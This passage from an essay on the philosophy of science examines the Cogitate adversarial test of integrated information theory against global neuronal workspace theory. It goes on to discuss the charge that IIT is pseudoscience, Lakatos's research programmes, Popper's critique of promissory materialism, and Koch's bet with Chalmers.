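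IIT, which identifies consciousness with integrated causal structure, locates it mainly at the back of the cortex, where dense local connections seem well suited to integration.

The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and her colleagues began planning the test in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025). *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The team, the Cogitate Consortium, reported its results in *Nature* in April 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 256 people: 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), and 34 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their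 skulls. They excluded some recordings and used about a third of the fMRI and MEG data to tune their analyses, so the main results come from 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG.

Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown from the front or from one side for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for two particular targets. When the targets were a face and an object, the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could study what happens when people see something without having to respond to it.

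| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what a person sees? | Mainly the back of the cortex; the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | The prefrontal cortex as well | Category in both; orientation at the back, with at most a trace in the prefrontal cortex |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is there | Two brief bursts, when it appears and when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back for category but not orientation; a prefrontal burst only when the picture appeared |
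| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is there | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Neither, on the measure chosen in advance |

To find out where the information was, the researchers trained computer programs to identify from brain activity what a person was looking at. With electrodes inside the skull, the programs distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent using the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They could also identify which way a face was turned, but only from activity at the back of the cortex. With MEG, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35 per cent, where chance among three directions is 33, and even that small advantage may have come from signals leaking forward.

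The most damaging result for GNWT was the absence of a second burst of activity when a picture disappeared. People then see a blank screen, so the contents of the workspace should change. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response to both the beginning and the end of a picture. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain this, because many of these electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared, and the analysis found the predicted pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

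IIT's main failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex. The electrodes recorded some synchrony there, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was at lower frequencies than IIT predicted. This is weaker evidence against IIT than the missing burst is against GNWT, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. A second measure, which the team added later, found brief connections between the prefrontal cortex and the specialised areas, as GNWT predicts.

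Duhem denied that an experiment could establish one theory by refuting its rival, because both might be false. Popper replied in a footnote that an experiment can still be crucial by falsifying a theory. The Cogitate experiment, which tested two theories against each other, came closer to Duhem's view than people might expect, because its results counted against parts of both theories and established neither.

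### How each side responded

IIT supporters Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi thought the results supported the theory's overall claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony mainly to the small number of electrodes, and suggested that the prediction might have been for the wrong frequencies. Recording with more electrodes could test the first explanation. The second is less convincing, since the low-frequency synchrony the researchers found did not last either.

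Stanislas Dehaene, GNWT's main author, replied that people probably became aware of each picture and then thought about something else before it disappeared. If nobody was paying attention to the picture's disappearance, it need not have caused ignition. Dehaene was rejecting the assumption that people consciously see a clearly visible picture for as long as it is there, which had seemed innocuous when everyone agreed on the experiment. A surprise memory test had confirmed that people were aware of the pictures, but it could not show for how long.

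Dehaene's reply satisfies Popper's rule because it leads to a new test. He suggested making the end of each picture more interesting, for example by having the object move behind a screen. If people then attended to its disappearance and the prefrontal cortex still did not respond, the evidence against GNWT would be stronger.

*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* gives a more favourable account of the results for GNWT. It points out that ignition followed the appearance of a picture, however long the picture was shown and whether or not it was relevant to the task. It gives the predicted period as 200 to 800 milliseconds, but the registered prediction was 300 to 500, and the wider period rules out fewer results. Its better objection is that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing,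 and GNWT is mainly meant to explain the difference between them.

Neither side gave up its theory. In his February 2026 lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene still presented ignition as a key prediction. Ferrante and colleagues had expected something like this. They tested claims about where in the brain the theories apply, because integrated information and global broadcasting are hard to test directly, and they noted that theorists could change the anatomy and keep the rest of the theory. They declined to give a verdict and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

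Other tests are under way, but so far only their protocols seem to have been published. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to compare the two theories in monkeys and mice, whose brains researchers can intervene in more freely than people's. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* concerns the patch of each eye that has no light receptors. IIT predicts that the connections between neurons should distort how people experience space there, even without neural activity. The researchers have registered the predictions of IIT and its rivals and will use Bayesian methods to compare how well each theory does.

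### Is IIT pseudoscience?

In September 2023, after the first Cogitate results appeared in the press, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to reports that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory. They argued that experiments had tested only auxiliary ideas that many other theories share, and that IIT should be labeled pseudoscience until the theory as a whole was testable.

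In an exchange published in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, critics argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that IIT explains consciousness in objective, testable terms and has developed mathematically and empirically for decades. They see the accusation as a sign of crisis in the rival view that consciousness is a kind of computation. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assess the charge and look for lessons for the whole field.

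The two sides use different criteria. The critics ask whether anything could refute the identity of consciousness with integrated information. The supporters point to predictions that follow from this identity together with facts about the brain. If we apply the critics' criterion strictly, very few theories will pass, because a theory's central claims hardly ever yield predictions on their own. GNWT would have trouble too, since the Cogitate experiment did not directly test whether broadcasting makes information conscious.

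Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, made a similar complaint about the letter. According to *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, he said that the letter had singled out IIT, and that other theories of consciousness also lack meaningful empirical tests because nobody has perfect brain scans. He is right about the scans, but the unfolding argument, if it works, shows that even perfect scans would not help IIT. Supporters of functionalist theories deny that their own theories have this problem. Hoel could reply that his work with Kleiner extends the difficulty to most theories.

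Calling a theory pseudoscience also suggests that its supporters protect it from refutation. Popper thought psychoanalysts, for example, often did this by using conventionalist stratagems. IIT's supporters agreed to a public test, let other people run it and admitted that one of their predictions had not come true. The critics may be right that IIT's core is untestable, but these supporters did more to expose the theory to failure than the label suggests.

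### Lakatos and the protected core

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists usually protect their central ideas and are often right to do so. He divided a theory into a *core* of claims that its supporters will not give up and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when a prediction fails. The core and its successive belts make up a *research programme*.

To stop such changes from being used to save any claim at all, Lakatos judged programmes by what the changes achieve. A programme is *progressive* if its new versions make novel predictions and some of these turn out to be true. Otherwise it is *degenerating*. Even then, Lakatos thought that only a better programme could overturn it, not a single experiment.

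In *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions*, Negro proposes judging theories of consciousness in this way. He thinks experiments like Cogitate's should push theorists to improve their theories, and he rejects the idea that each experiment should eliminate a competitor. He also thinks Dehaene was entirely rational to defend GNWT after some of its predictions failed. Negro suggests three criteria for deciding how much a prediction should count.

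One consideration is whether the theory predicted a fact or only accommodated it. Negro borrows a comparison from Robert Nozick: one archer hits the bullseye, and another hits a blank wall and draws a bullseye around the arrow. Lakatos came to draw the distinction by whether the theory was built to explain the fact, rather than by when the fact was discovered, though Negro leaves open whether to draw it this way. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but Einstein did not construct general relativity to explain the orbit, so the orbit still supported his theory. By Lakatos's reasoning, Sperling's 1960 letter experiment supports IIT if IIT explains it naturally, as IIT's supporters say it does. The experiment gives less support to Lamme's theory, which it helped to inspire.

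Negro also considers how far a prediction is from the theory's core, because a prediction's failure matters less the further the prediction is from that core. IIT's core is that consciousness is integrated information. A particular formula for Φ is one step away, and the prediction about the back of the cortex is further away because it also requires assumptions about anatomy. GNWT's core is that consciousness is global broadcasting. To predict anything about the prefrontal cortex, supporters have to add that certain neurons with long fibres do the broadcasting and that the prefrontal cortex has many of them.

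This is reasonable as a description of how evidence works, but it could reward theorists for making their central ideas hard to test against data. The criterion is fair only if people also apply it to successes, so if the missing prefrontal burst is weak evidence against broadcasting, the first burst should be weak evidence for it.

The remaining criterion is *boldness*. A prediction is bold if other theories do not make it and it would probably fail if the theory were false. In 1919, for example, Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arc seconds, about twice the Newtonian figure, and the measurements favoured Einstein. Cogitate's predictions about location were less distinctive. Several other theories give the prefrontal cortex an important role, and others, such as Lamme's, emphasise the back of the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond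 Cortical Signatures*, conclude that such an experiment can challenge a whole class of theories without showing which member to prefer. They think the experiment succeeded as a method, because the researchers fixed the criteria in advance and reported the results against them, but that it left just as many theories in contention.

IIT makes the bolder prediction that inactive neurons can contribute to an experience, provided they could still fire. If that is right, even a perfect recording of silence from the woman with the flat EEG would not establish that her neurons contributed nothing. A defender of the neural-cause claim who adopted this idea would have to count a neuron's ability to fire as a neural cause, so the claim would rule out less. But the defender could also predict that the experience will stop if a drug makes the silent neurons unable to fire, which would make the repair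 more acceptable. Some philosophers still doubt that anyone can test the idea.

### The neural-cause claim as a core

Cogitate could not have refuted the neural-cause claim, because both theories it tested explain human experience in terms of the brain. They differ on which parts of the brain matter. Failed predictions of this kind remove hypotheses from the protective belt around the claim, much as a blank scan of the visual cortex would.

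We can therefore treat the claim as the core of a research programme and ask how its supporters respond to difficult cases. Suppose the woman's report is one of several from patients with flat EEGs, and researchers propose that the hippocampus stays active in these patients. They use recordings from deep in the brain to predict, before hearing any reports, which patients will later describe an experience. If they are usually right, the difficult cases have led to a discovery, and the programme is progressive.

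Another group might start with the same proposal but find that the hippocampus was inactive. It then suggests the brainstem and, when that proves inactive too, activity from before the circulation stopped. When somebody dates an experience too late for this, the group proposes a few scattered neurons that no electrode can detect. Each suggestion is possible, and the neural-cause claim may still be true, but the programme is degenerating because the group only adjusts its explanation to fit the latest result.

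By this standard, much of the work on near-death experiences is still accommodation. Martial and her colleagues built their NEPTUNE model to explain reports of peace, visions and leaving one's body, so these reports cannot give it much independent support. A correct prediction about something not used to build it would support the model more. For example, if one type of serotonin receptor produces the visions, patients already taking a drug that blocks this receptor when they have a cardiac arrest should report fewer visions.

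The wider programme has a better record, including evidence from brain stimulation and brain damage. A transmission theorist such as James could accept nearly all of it, but his theory did not lead anyone to it. If only a better programme can replace an existing one, critics need more than a collection of cases that neuroscience has failed to explain. They would need to use a theory to predict when experiences without neural causes occur, and then find them.

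Lakatos never said how long a programme may degenerate before its supporters should abandon it. Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard has no practical force without a time limit, because if it is reasonable to wait a little, it may be reasonable to wait a little longer. Under Lakatos's standard, a defender of the neural-cause claim could put off abandoning it indefinitely.

### Promises with and without a date

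Popper made a related complaint about materialists in 1977. In *The New Promissory Materialism*, he describes people who admit that materialism is not tenable at present but promise that it will be. They say that as brain research advances, we will talk less about thoughts and experiences and more about brain processes, until the mind-body problem disappears. They add that this has already happened with talk of witches and will happen with talk of the mind "soon enough", though perhaps not in our lifetimes.

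Since "soon enough" sets no deadline, this prophecy can never be proved false. Popper also calls it baseless, because its supporters did not try to derive it from a survey of recent brain research. He adds that ceasing to talk about cats or elephants will not abolish them.

Popper then imagines a better reply from a physicalist, who could argue that all observations involve theory and that later theories have often corrected what people once regarded as facts. Reports of subjective experience might eventually be rejected, as reports of demons were. Popper agrees that this is possible, but says it proves too little, because every statement of fact is fallible, including the statement that there are elephants. In his view, the physicalist has only made a promise about the future, in the hope that "something will turn up".

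Popper criticised the promise that talk of experience will disappear. Defenders of the neural-cause claim don't have to make that promise, since they accept that experiences exist. But if they answer every unexplained case by saying that someone will eventually find the neural cause, they too are relying on a promise about future discoveries.

A physicalist can answer that brain research has explained much that was once mysterious, so it is reasonable to expect it to explain more and to be patient about what remains unexplained. This is a better argument than the appeal to fallibility, because it relies on a record that could have been bad and may still become so. The record supports continuing to look for neural causes. It gives weaker support to the claim that every case has one, since the cases that have resisted explanation may differ from those already explained.

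In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* cites the Cogitate results in support. The loss showed that one of the field's leaders had been too optimistic about how quickly the search would succeed, but it did not refute the neural-cause claim. Koch then bet Chalmers again, for another 25 years.
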